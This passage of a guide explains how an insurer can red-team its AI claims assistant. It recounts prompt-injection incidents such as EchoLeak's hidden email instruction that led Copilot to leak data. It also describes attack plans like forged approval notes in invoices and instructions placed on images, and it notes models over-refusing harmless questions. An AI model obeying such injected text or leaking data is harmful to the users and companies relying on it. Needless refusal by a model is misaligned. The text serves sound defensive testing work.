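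The filters also did badly on dangers they were designed for. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a published F1 score of 0.94 on its own test set, but it scored 0.34 on Bloomberg's examples of violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect filter scores 1.) Newer filters may do better, and an input that gets past a filter doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Annotators labelled 772 of 7,340 outputs unsafe. But a buyer can't assume that a filter's published score will hold in its own business.

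The insurer can't just use Bloomberg's list either, because insurance companies may have risks of their own, as Gehrmann and colleagues note. Suppose the assistant politely persuades a claimant to withdraw a valid claim. A general filter is unlikely to stop the message, because it contains nothing offensive or dangerous.

A product's users may also differ from the people its testers had in mind. Gehrmann and colleagues observe that safety analyses tend to focus on adults typing in English in a Western setting. The insurer's customers may include someone who switches between two languages in one email and a garage owner who photographs handwritten bills. Even if the supplier has tested both languages, it has probably not tested them mixed together, and certainly not with this insurer's policies.

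### Three failures in real products

Tools and ordinary software are harder to study in a controlled experiment because every company connects them differently, so documented failures are better evidence. For instance, Microsoft's red team found a conventional server flaw in one of the AI products it tested.

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs discovered that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files. It then followed an instruction hidden in the email and put confidential data into a web address in its reply. The program that displayed the reply loaded that address without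 the employee clicking it, which sent the data to the attacker.

Several defences had to fail for the attack to work. A classifier that detects prompt injection missed the email because it was worded like a normal request to a human colleague. A filter that removes outside links didn't catch links written in one particular way. A third defence limited which websites the display program could contact, but one of the approved sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch pages from other sites.

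A test of the model alone could have shown that it sometimes follows instructions in an email, but not that there were gaps in the link filter or the list of approved sites, which are ordinary software. Microsoft was better placed to find the whole chain than OpenAI, whose models Copilot uses, because Microsoft built all of these layers. A customer with a test mailbox might also have found the flaw, since Aim Labs found it from outside Microsoft, but only Microsoft could fix it. Microsoft had also seen a similar flaw in Copilot before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which a malicious email led to a data leak, although the victim had to click a link.

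Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, warns that other RAG chatbots and agents may have the same kind of weakness. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, had already seen related attacks in a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises whenever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The claims assistant needs the first two because its job is to read medical bills and emails from strangers. The insurer has more choice about the third, and could, for example, let the assistant draft replies but not send them, and stop the drafts from loading outside images.

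#### Copilot and the confidential emails

A year later, Copilot exposed confidential emails without an attacker. Companies can label an email confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule to stop software from using labelled material. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reports that on January 21, 2026, customers began to complain that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the bug affected the Sent and Draft folders. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in February.

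The cause was a code error in the software that decides what the model may read. The model summarised what it received, so no test of the model would have found the bug. Microsoft, or any customer that used the labels, could have found it by checking labelled emails in every folder, and customers were the ones who reported it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a simple check, in which the writer asked Copilot about an invented "Project Bunny" mentioned only in a labelled email. Copilot correctly declined to disclose the contents, but the writer ran the check only after a reader had alerted him to the problem, and by then Microsoft had repaired his system. The insurer could run the same check every week on files that only its medical assessors may see.

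#### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software for managing a company's internal work, and its Now Assist platform lets customers set up AI agents. AppOmni, a security company, reported that these agents could find one another and work together in ways the customer had not intended. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could exploit this through prompt injection to copy data or change records. Aaron Costello of AppOmni told the site that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of default settings. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such agents, so it benefits when customers worry about this problem, but they can check their own settings.

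The same design could cause trouble at the insurer. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another can change a policyholder's bank details. The first can do little by itself and looks safe when tested alone. If it can get the second to act for it, a doctored invoice might redirect every later payment to a fraudster.

Testing the underlying model would not have revealed which agents could call on one another. That depends on the agents and settings each customer chooses, so the customer was best placed to find out. But customers would have had little published evidence. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists no safety evaluations or outside testing in its entry covering Now Assist, though unpublished tests may exist. AppOmni recommends that customers supervise the agents, turn off settings that let them act without approval, and separate agents with different duties.

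### What the supplier can find more cheaply

Having every customer look for every flaw would be wasteful. Reddy and Gujral report that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If each had hired people to look for EchoLeak, they would have paid for the same search thousands of times and still needed Microsoft to fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed it once, on its own servers, and SecurityWeek reports that customers did not have to do anything. The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* reports that a later flaw also required no customer action.

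The studies of retrieval also suggest that suppliers' tests have some value for comparing models. An and colleagues found that models' safety ranking without documents mostly carried over when documents were added, and concluded that the safest bare model will probably remain the safest. But in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe with relevant ones. Even so, choosing a model with good test results is a sensible first step, and far cheaper than trying to repair a bad one with filters.

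The insurer can therefore leave most of the testing for general jailbreaks, and for a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions, to the model's supplier, which can retrain the model for everyone. It can also leave most of the search for code errors in the products it buys to their sellers, which have to fix them. The insurer still has to test its own document store, system prompt, permissions, fine-tuned model and connection to the payment system. No other customer has the same combination, so nobody else is likely to find its faults. Sellers and customers share responsibility for default settings. ServiceNow could choose safer defaults for all its customers, but only the customer knows which of its agents need to cooperate.

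A company that relies on a supplier also has to wait for the supplier to fix flaws. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the full fix in May. There is no evidence that criminals used the flaw in those four months, but customers could not have known that they were exposed. A company that had kept Copilot from accessing its most sensitive files would have risked less.

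### When a pass expires

A test result applies to the version that was tested, and suppliers retire models on their own schedule. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists models that OpenAI would shut down on July 23, 2026, including computer-use-preview-2025-03-11. That shutdown date is a little over sixteen months after the date in the model's name. A company that spent several of those months testing a product built on the model would have had perhaps a year of use before having to start again with another one.

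According to Private DevOps, once OpenAI removes a dated version of GPT-5, requests for that exact version return an error, which makes the retirement hard to miss. An automatic upgrade is easier to overlook because a customer's product could keep running with a different model. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud service to begin on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model there. The software around a model can also be shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for Agent Builder, a tool for building agents.

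A better model can make a product less safe if the old one was safe only because it performed poorly. In An and colleagues' tests, Gemma-7B seemed almost unaffected by retrieved documents, but it refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, often because it wrongly judged the documents irrelevant. Suppose the insurer's old model had overlooked the fraud manual for the same reason. A replacement that reads documents properly would find the passage on staged accidents and might repeat it to a customer.

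This won't happen with every upgrade. Among Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models, those that used documents best on harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.70. But with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five. The insurer should test the replacement without assuming it will be safer or more dangerous.

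Old test results also go out of date when the insurer changes the product, for example when a lawyer adds a sentence to the system prompt or the IT department raises the limit for automatic payments. The document store changes whenever a customer sends an email, so even an unaltered product will process texts its testers never saw.

The formula r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q) gives a rough guide to what needs retesting. A new model changes G, which affects every response, so the insurer should repeat all the tests before the switch. A new system prompt changes i, which also affects every response, though a shorter run may be enough if the change is small. A new type of document changes D and mainly requires tests with such documents. Raising the payment limit changes none of these terms, so the model will respond exactly as before. But a doctored invoice that used to cost the insurer €200 might now cost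 €5,000, so the insurer should review failures it had accepted as too small to be worth fixing.

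## How does an in-house red team test a system?

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method of Microsoft's own red team and five of its cases in a detailed account published by the company. The team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. Microsoft is a supplier, but most of what the team tests is closer to the claims assistant than to a bare model. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's word for AI assistants built into other software. The insurer can use the same method on a smaller scale.

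### The five parts of a finding

Microsoft's team describes each attack or failure in five parts. The system is the model or application under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are the methods they use, written in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that results.

The team starts its planning with impact, even though impact comes last in the scheme. Testers who start from a list of known attacks may spend a week getting the claims assistant to write insulting poems, which would embarrass the insurer but cost it little. If they start from a fraudulent payment, they can work backwards through the steps it requires. Someone has to get text to the model, the model has to act on it, and the payment software has to accept the result. Each step gives the team something to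 test. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that starting from impact makes useful findings more likely, and they advise teams to ask what the system can do and where people will use it.

A red team can also skip tests that rely on abilities the system lacks. Large models can often read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but a small model may not understand it at all. If it doesn't, hiding attacks in base64 would waste time.

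The actor in a test can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately. They give only brief reasons, but the view seems right. Ordinary users have no warning, unlike someone who spends an hour breaking a chatbot to get harmful output, and they far outnumber attackers.

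In one case, the testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. They held long conversations with chatbots and looked for replies that could hurt such a person. Because a list of forbidden words is little help in judging those replies, the team has been writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and grade the possible harm by severity. The claims assistant needs this kind of test too, because people often contact an insurer after a death, a fire or a serious accident.

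Bullwinkel and colleagues give no attack success rates for their cases and don't compare Microsoft's team with hired firms or other testers. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish. The paper is therefore good evidence of what an in-house team can find, but not that such a team finds more than an outside one would, or finds it more cheaply. The missing rates matter less for the individual cases, because one working attack proves that a flaw exists. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept this use of red teaming and criticize only teams that compare success rates.

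### Inventory and permission

Before attacking anything, the insurer's team lists the assistant's components and what it can access, including the exact model version, the system prompt, the filters, the document store, the software that extracts text from attachments, and every permission the assistant has. The list should describe what is actually running, which may differ from the design documents. Suppose the team discovers that customers' questions can bring up passages from the fraud manual, and that nobody has updated the text-extraction software for three years.

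Old software can be as dangerous as a badly trained model. Microsoft's team tested a product that used AI to process videos and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a program for handling video files. The testers scanned the product's services, uploaded a specially made file and watched for a response that revealed details of internal resources. The flaw, called server-side request forgery, lets an outsider make a server send requests to places the outsider can't reach directly. An attacker could have used it to gain higher privileges in the system. The product's owners updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. The claims assistant regularly opens files from strangers, so its extraction software needs the same check.

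The team then gets written permission that names the testers, the dates, the systems they may attack, the methods they may not use, and a person who can stop the test. The insurer can give permission only for what it owns. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a guide for developers, tells customers of the company's testing service to submit only assets they own or have express authority to test. A model supplier's terms may add further limits. The team works on a copy of the assistant with invented customers and an empty payment account. It also blocks the copy's outgoing email, because some tests of AI systems have harmed outsiders.

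### From threat model to attack plan

The team now writes its threat models. Claims handlers can help, because they know which frauds people attempt and which mistakes lead to complaints. In Microsoft's scheme, three of the threat models might look like this:

| | Doctored invoice | Badly scanned bill | Bereaved customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant and payment connection | Assistant and text-extraction software | Assistant's replies to customers |
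| Actor | Dishonest policyholder with an email account | Honest policyholder | Honest policyholder in distress |
| Technique | Hide instructions in a document | Send blurred and crooked scans | Play the customer over several emails |
| Suspected weakness | Model obeys text in documents, and nothing else checks the payment | Software loses decimal points | Nothing tells the assistant when to pass a case to a person |
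| Impact | Payment for a repair that never took place | Wrong payment or wrongful refusal | Avoidable distress, or a valid claim abandoned |

In the attack plan, the team turns each column into test cases. For the doctored invoice, it might prepare 30 invoices for imaginary repairs, each with a hidden instruction, and plan to send each one 10 times. It records the number of attempts so that it can repeat the same test after the fixes to the system.

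The team also has to define in its plan what counts as a successful attack before anyone starts testing. It might decide that an attack succeeds if the assistant approves a payment that no clerk has authorised, but not if the assistant only says it will look into the claim. If testers decide this afterwards, they may be tempted to count whatever they got.

Without a clear definition of failure, a test can overstate how often a system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any company would forbid. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. The original study had reported a jailbreak success rate of over 80% in that category and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Much of that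 figure may have come from models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

The team should count excessive caution as a failure too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which sells red teaming, writes one topic in four ways and checks that a model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The insurer's team can similarly mix honest invoices with the doctored ones, so that an assistant can't pass by rejecting everything.

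### Probing by hand

Testers usually start by attacking the system by hand, because the team doesn't yet know which attacks are worth automating. For example, a tester working on an insurer's claims assistant might start with ordinary claims to learn how it behaves, then hide a plain order to pay in an invoice. Suppose the assistant ignores the order. She reads a few real claim files, notices how clerks record their approvals, and hides a forged note in the same style. This time the assistant sometimes pays. A general list of attacks probably wouldn't include this one, because it depends on how this insurer's clerks write.

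Simple methods like hers are often enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to optimise the text sent to it, and sometimes better. They cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled an automated detector. The pages' makers had mostly relied on tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. The optimised attacks also need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which a customer rarely has.

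In one of Microsoft's own cases, which is more relevant to an insurer, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on top of an image. The insurer's team should therefore send some of its doctored invoices as photographs as well as ordinary documents.

A person can also combine weaknesses that look minor separately. In another operation, Microsoft's testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions that made the product write a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. The testers had to understand the result of each step before choosing the next.

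### What the tools automate

Once the forged note has worked a few times, the team wants to know how often it works and which changes make it more effective. Sending hundreds of invoices by hand would take days, but software can do it overnight. Three free tools are widely used, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists their status as of November 9, 2026.

| Tool | Owner | Licence | Latest release | Best suited to |
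|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 0.17.1 (October 16) | Scanning a model for known weaknesses |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 1.1.0 (September 4) | Attacks over several turns that a security team scripts itself |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | 0.125.1 (October 25) | Testing an application each time its developers change it |

garak is the easiest to picture. It contains "probes", which send prompts of a particular kind, and "detectors", which check the responses for a particular failure. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* explains that it sends each prompt 10 times by default, reports a failure rate for each probe and keeps a log of the successful attacks. It can connect to almost any web service that returns text, so the insurer can aim it at the whole assistant and not only at the model. By default it runs every probe it has. Many of those look for slurs, malware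 or other problems that have little to do with invoices, so the team should choose the relevant ones and write its own.

PyRIT, an open framework released by Microsoft (2024), helps people write their own attacks, with collections of prompts, converters that translate or encode them, scorers for the responses, and ready-made attack strategies. One strategy, PAIR, uses a second model as the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, a scorer rates the answer, and the attacker uses the rating to write a better prompt. The insurer's team could give the attacking model the forged note and have it produce variations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT moved Microsoft's team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. Microsoft (2025) has also built PyRIT into a managed service, the AI Red Teaming Agent in Microsoft Foundry.

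Promptfoo generates hostile test cases and can run them automatically whenever a developer changes the product. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying the company that makes Promptfoo, and the project page describes the tool as part of OpenAI and still open source. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, far more than the 300 attempts in the insurer's plan. OpenAI's ownership could be a conflict of interest when an insurer uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's, though anyone can inspect the code.

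A tool that attacks only a bare model would miss most of the insurer's problem. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack the real application, plant instructions in documents and web pages, hold multi-turn conversations, and run on every release.

None of these tools can determine which harms matter to the insurer, or whether a payment was right under a policy they have never processed. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that automated scoring works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity. The insurer will need a claims handler to judge whether an answer about a burst pipe was wrong, and perhaps a doctor to check whether a summary of a medical bill left out something important.

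Testing across languages and cultures also requires human judgement, because whether a reply is harmful or insulting can depend on the culture. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that refusals trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, but the team warns that this may not hold for languages with less training data.

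### Repeating each attack

A single attempt shows little about how often a failure happens. When Microsoft tested a text-to-image program for gender bias, the testers wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. One picture of a female secretary with a male boss wouldn't have proved bias, so they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand. The paper reproduces four of the images but doesn't give the counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was. The insurer could run a similar test by submitting one claim many times and changing only the customer's name.

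Suppose the 300 attempts with doctored invoices produce 12 payments, all from 3 of the 30 invoices. The report should give the number of attempts and the success rate both per attempt (4%) and per invoice (10%), because extra attempts alone can make an attack look stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The first method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second's was based on a single response. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison didn't show which method was better.

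They also tried a much cruder attack on Llama 2 7B, an older open model. They sent each of 160 harmful prompts 50 times, without disguise, at a setting that makes responses more random. The model gave a harmful response at least once for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, though with a different grader. The insurer's team should likewise send its plain order to pay 300 times. If the plain order produces 11 payments, the 12 produced by the forged note are no evidence that forging the clerks' style helps.

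### Checking the automated grader

The test system's payment log records which invoices the assistant approved, so the team can count payments without interpreting anything. Replies to customers are harder to score. If the assistant writes 1,000 of them, the team will probably use another model to flag those that reveal someone else's medical details, and that model will make mistakes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these mistakes. Let α be the true success rate of the attacks. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that the grader reports will on average be:

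TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 1% of the replies leak medical details, and the grader catches 90% of the leaks but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. The measured leak rate will be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. When real failures are rare, most flagged replies can be false alarms even if the grader seems accurate.

Grading errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more failures on the second, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. This could easily happen when the insurer compares its assistant before and after a repair, because the repair may change how the assistant phrases its answers.

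Graders both miss violations and raise false alarms. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two safety experts check 270 responses. Its grader agreed with the experts on 234, missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 out of all 270 responses, but the grader missed about 13% of the actual violations. In *SARSteer* (2025), a check of 500 responses found 43 false alarms and only 3 misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as advice on prevention. Such a grader might also flag an assistant that politely explains why it can't discuss another customer's illness.

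*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated graders. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected responses that one automated grader had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and judged only 1,437 harmful, about 22% (the paper's text mistakenly gives this as the harmless share). Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the responses. Agreement among graders wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either, since on some topics they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

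These results probably exaggerate how bad graders are over a whole test, because the sample left out plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The models were also fairly small. But the success rate is based on flagged responses, so a team that doesn't read them could publish a rate that is badly wrong. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates many slightly altered attempts, which gives the grader more chances to make a mistake.

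The insurer's team should therefore have people read every reply the grader flagged, or a random sample if there are too many, and a random sample of those it passed. Two people should label the same replies independently, without knowing the grader's verdict or whether a reply came from before or after the repair. If they often disagree, the definition of a violation probably needs rewriting. There are no accepted standards for choosing these people. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some researchers used students or colleagues and one recruited workers online. For insurance claims, experienced claims handlers are the obvious choice.

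### Severity and the report

The team then decides which findings are most urgent. In Scale AI's method, as Oathout and colleagues describe it, graders score the request before they read the response, because a harmless answer can make a malicious request look innocent. They then score the response by how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together give a rating of critical, high or medium. For example, a working program that scans for security holes is rated medium if the user asked to check his own code and critical if he named a target. Graders also consider the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a dangerous job into harmless-looking parts.

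This method suits misuse by attackers better than accidents, so the insurer also needs to consider how many customers a fault could affect. Suppose the assistant can approve up to €200 without a clerk. The forged note then costs at most €200 each time, but the team might rate it as high because anyone with an email account can keep sending it. Suppose the tests with bad scans also showed that the extraction software sometimes loses a decimal point, so that the assistant pays €180 on an €18 bill. Each error is smaller, but the fault could affect hundreds of honest customers a month. The team would rank this fault too low if it considered only the largest possible single loss.

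For each finding, the report gives the five parts of Microsoft's scheme, the exact product version, the steps to reproduce the failure, the number of attempts and successes, and a few transcripts. A conventional security flaw usually recurs every time someone repeats the steps, but a language model's failure may not. A developer who tries the forged note twice without success could wrongly conclude that the problem is gone, so the report should state how many attempts a developer will probably need. If 4% of attempts succeed, a developer needs about 73 attempts on randomly chosen invoices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one payment, or far fewer with the three invoices that worked.

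The red team's report should also list the attacks that failed and the parts of the system that nobody tested, so that managers don't mistake a gap in the testing for a clean result. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies the risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

### Retesting and the rule of three

After the repair, the team sends the same invoices again. It also sends new variations, because the repair may block only the original wording. Then it checks that honest customers still get their money. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks. This is one reason Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair, known as a break-fix cycle.

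The team can turn its findings into permanent tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* describes RAMPART, a free tool built on PyRIT. CyberScoop reports that RAMPART is for testing a product during development, while PyRIT is for testing finished systems. Developers write each finding as a test, and RAMPART runs it whenever the product changes. RAMPART can check which tools an agent used and what happened as a result, so a test for the claims assistant can check whether it made a payment, regardless of what it wrote in its reply.

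RAMPART can also repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That would be far too lenient for payments. Over 10 runs, an assistant that pays one doctored invoice in ten would pass the test about 93% of the time. Even if the team allowed no failures, it would still pass 35% of the time, because 10 runs are too few.

A simple rule shows how many runs are enough. It starts from (1 − p)^n, the chance that n independent attempts with success rate p all fail. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

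(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 attempts would fail no more than about 5% of the time. The rule also applies to the replies that the grader passed. If people read 100 of them, chosen at random, and find no leaks, up to about 3% of the passed replies could still contain one.

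The insurer's team sent 30 invoices 10 times each, so its 300 attempts are not independent. To estimate the share of such invoices that could get through, the team should use a sample size of 30, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 10%. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need to try about 300 different invoices and have none get through.

Even then, the limit applies only to the kind of attack that the team tried. If all 300 invoices hide the instruction in the text, the team cannot calculate from them how often a fraudster would succeed by putting it in a photograph or spreading it over three emails.

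The kind of repair therefore matters as well as the count. If the insurer only rewrites the system prompt to warn the assistant about forged notes, the assistant may still accept some of them, and the team needs hundreds of varied invoices to estimate how many. If the payment software instead requires an approval from the clerks' own system, which no customer can write to, a forged note can't authorise a payment even if the model accepts it. The team then only needs an ordinary software test, which may take an afternoon, to check that the new control works and can't be bypassed.

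## Who should be on an in-house red team, and when is it worth its cost?

Few people have all the skills needed to test the claims assistant. Checking the text-extraction software and the payment connection requires ordinary software security skills. Choosing the number of attempts and checking the automated grader requires some knowledge of machine learning and statistics. Noticing how clerks record their approvals, or that an answer about a burst pipe is wrong, requires experience with claims.

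Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, adds linguistics and psychology to the list and reports that many successful testers come from unusual backgrounds, such as art or writing. This seems plausible, since a tester has to write well to forge a note in the clerks' style. She also claims that retraining an existing security team isn't enough and that companies need a dedicated AI security team. But Peterson works in marketing for TrojAI, which sells AI security products, and she doesn't compare the results of retrained and dedicated teams.

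In-house red teams are most likely to lack non-technical skills. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on their earlier research, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe that employees who test their own company's AI usually understand the technology but may have little training in languages, law or ethics, and that their employers don't reward them for acquiring it. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, but most came from cybersecurity or from teams that deal with abuse on online platforms. Only one of the 17 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming in China, was a subject expert.

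### What to employ and what to borrow

Of these people, the insurer only needs to employ those who take weeks or months to learn its systems. It can borrow or temporarily hire those who can be useful within a day. A doctor can grade summaries of medical bills after a short briefing, but a security tester needs weeks to learn how the assistant, the document store and the payment software fit together, and the insurer loses that knowledge if she leaves after one test.

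| Skill | Work on the claims assistant | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Attack permissions, file handling and the payment connection | Permanent tester, perhaps from the existing security team |
| Machine learning | Plan repeated attempts, adapt tools, check graders | Permanent tester, or a data scientist from another product |
| Claims | Invent realistic frauds, judge payments and replies | Claims handlers on loan for a few days per test |
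| Medicine | Grade summaries of medical bills | Doctor hired by the day |
| Law | Decide which answers would break insurance rules | Company lawyer for a few hours |
| Languages | Write and grade messages in customers' languages | Bilingual staff, or translators hired by the day |

Borrowed experts need help getting started. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes that policy analysts, product managers and subject experts increasingly take part in red teaming but may not know its technical vocabulary. The paper's tool lets testers start from a persona instead. For example, a claims handler could describe a garage owner who pads his bills, and the software would use the description to vary the attacks. The paper leaves to future research how well this works for people without a technical background.

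Experts also need to be paid. Gillespie and colleagues point out that AI companies have often rewarded outside experts with prestige, free use of their models or job opportunities. An insurer can't offer a doctor much prestige, so it should budget for her fee.

### Four ways to organise the work

| Structure | Coverage | Speed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | The riskiest products, in depth | Slow when products have to queue | Small changes go untested |
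| Testers in product groups | One product each, almost continuously | Fast | Deadline pressure and inconsistent methods |
| Central team with trained staff elsewhere | Most products, at varying depth | Fast for routine reviews | Limited skill outside the central team |
| Part-time group | One or two products, before big releases | Depends on when members are free | Members' regular jobs come first |

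A central red team like Microsoft's can reuse what it learns from one product on the next, and it has enough work to justify building its own tools, as Microsoft did with PyRIT. An insurer with a single AI product would struggle to keep such a team busy.

Testers in product groups hear about a new system prompt on the day somebody writes it. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies do smaller-scale testing throughout product development, alongside the work of their well-known central teams. But as *PersonaTeaming* points out, red teaming then competes for time and attention within the release cycle. A tester who finds something odd the day before a launch is under pressure to call it minor. Gillespie and colleagues add that employees may not be able to refuse a testing assignment or raise concerns in public.

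#### Commonwealth Bank's security champions

Australia's Commonwealth Bank combines a central security team with more than 1,200 "security champions" in other departments. The bank has trained these champions, mostly engineers, product owners and other technical staff, to deal with security risks in their own work. According to iTnews' *CBA looks to GenAI to assist 1200 'security champions'*, champions now do 70% of the bank's upfront security reviews. If all reviews take equal effort, a central team that does the remaining 30% can support more than three times as many reviews as it could do alone.

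The bank also reports that reviews became four times as fast, that it now makes twice as many technology changes, and that incidents fell by a factor of 2.5. One of its executives presented these figures at a supplier's conference, and other improvements at the bank may explain part of these results. The programme took three to four years to build.

The champions review software security in general rather than attack AI products, and reviewing a design against known risks is easier to teach than inventing an attack such as a forged approval note. A champion in the claims department could still help the insurer's red team a lot, for instance by reporting that the assistant is about to get access to a new folder.

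Capital Brief's *CBA considers limiting customer use of external AI* reports that the bank also requires an employee independent of the developer to check an AI system's privacy, accuracy and stability before sign-off. The bank says only that AI applications "may undergo security testing such as penetration testing" before launch. CommBank's *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025) describes a separate unit of technologists, psychologists, economists, designers and ethnographers that tests how people experience the bank's AI. This unit isn't a red team, but its psychologists could help one.

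#### GOV.UK Chat's borrowed testers

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) has built GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using official guidance. GDS buys its models from Anthropic and doesn't sell AI, so its position resembles the insurer's. It has relied largely on borrowed staff to attack the assistant. Colleagues from across government tried to break the system before any outside user saw it (GDS, *The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024).

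The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that internal testing had produced jailbreaks, and it strengthened the filters in response. It later organised red teaming with two other government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. According to GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), content designers and legal advisers also helped to design the filters. GDS's own data scientists handled the routine work, testing changes against fixed data sets and reading conversation logs.

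Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that users made 508 jailbreak attempts over two public pilots and that the assistant's safeguards stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.6%, but one user may have made many similar attempts. A jailbreak that nobody noticed wouldn't be in the count. Most users in a government pilot also have little to gain from a jailbreak, unlike a fraudster who wants a payment.

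The case shows that a deployer can find and fix real flaws without a permanent red team. GDS had an unusual advantage, though, because it belongs to the same government department as the AI Security Institute, which specialises in testing advanced models. An insurer would have to make do with its own security staff and claims handlers, or pay for similar expertise.

For a single claims assistant, a part-time group with one permanent lead is probably enough. The lead should get the members' managers to agree to fixed dates in advance, because otherwise they will cancel the test when claims has a busy week. Once the insurer has AI products in several departments, it can train a champion in each and start building a central team around the lead.

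### The strain on testers

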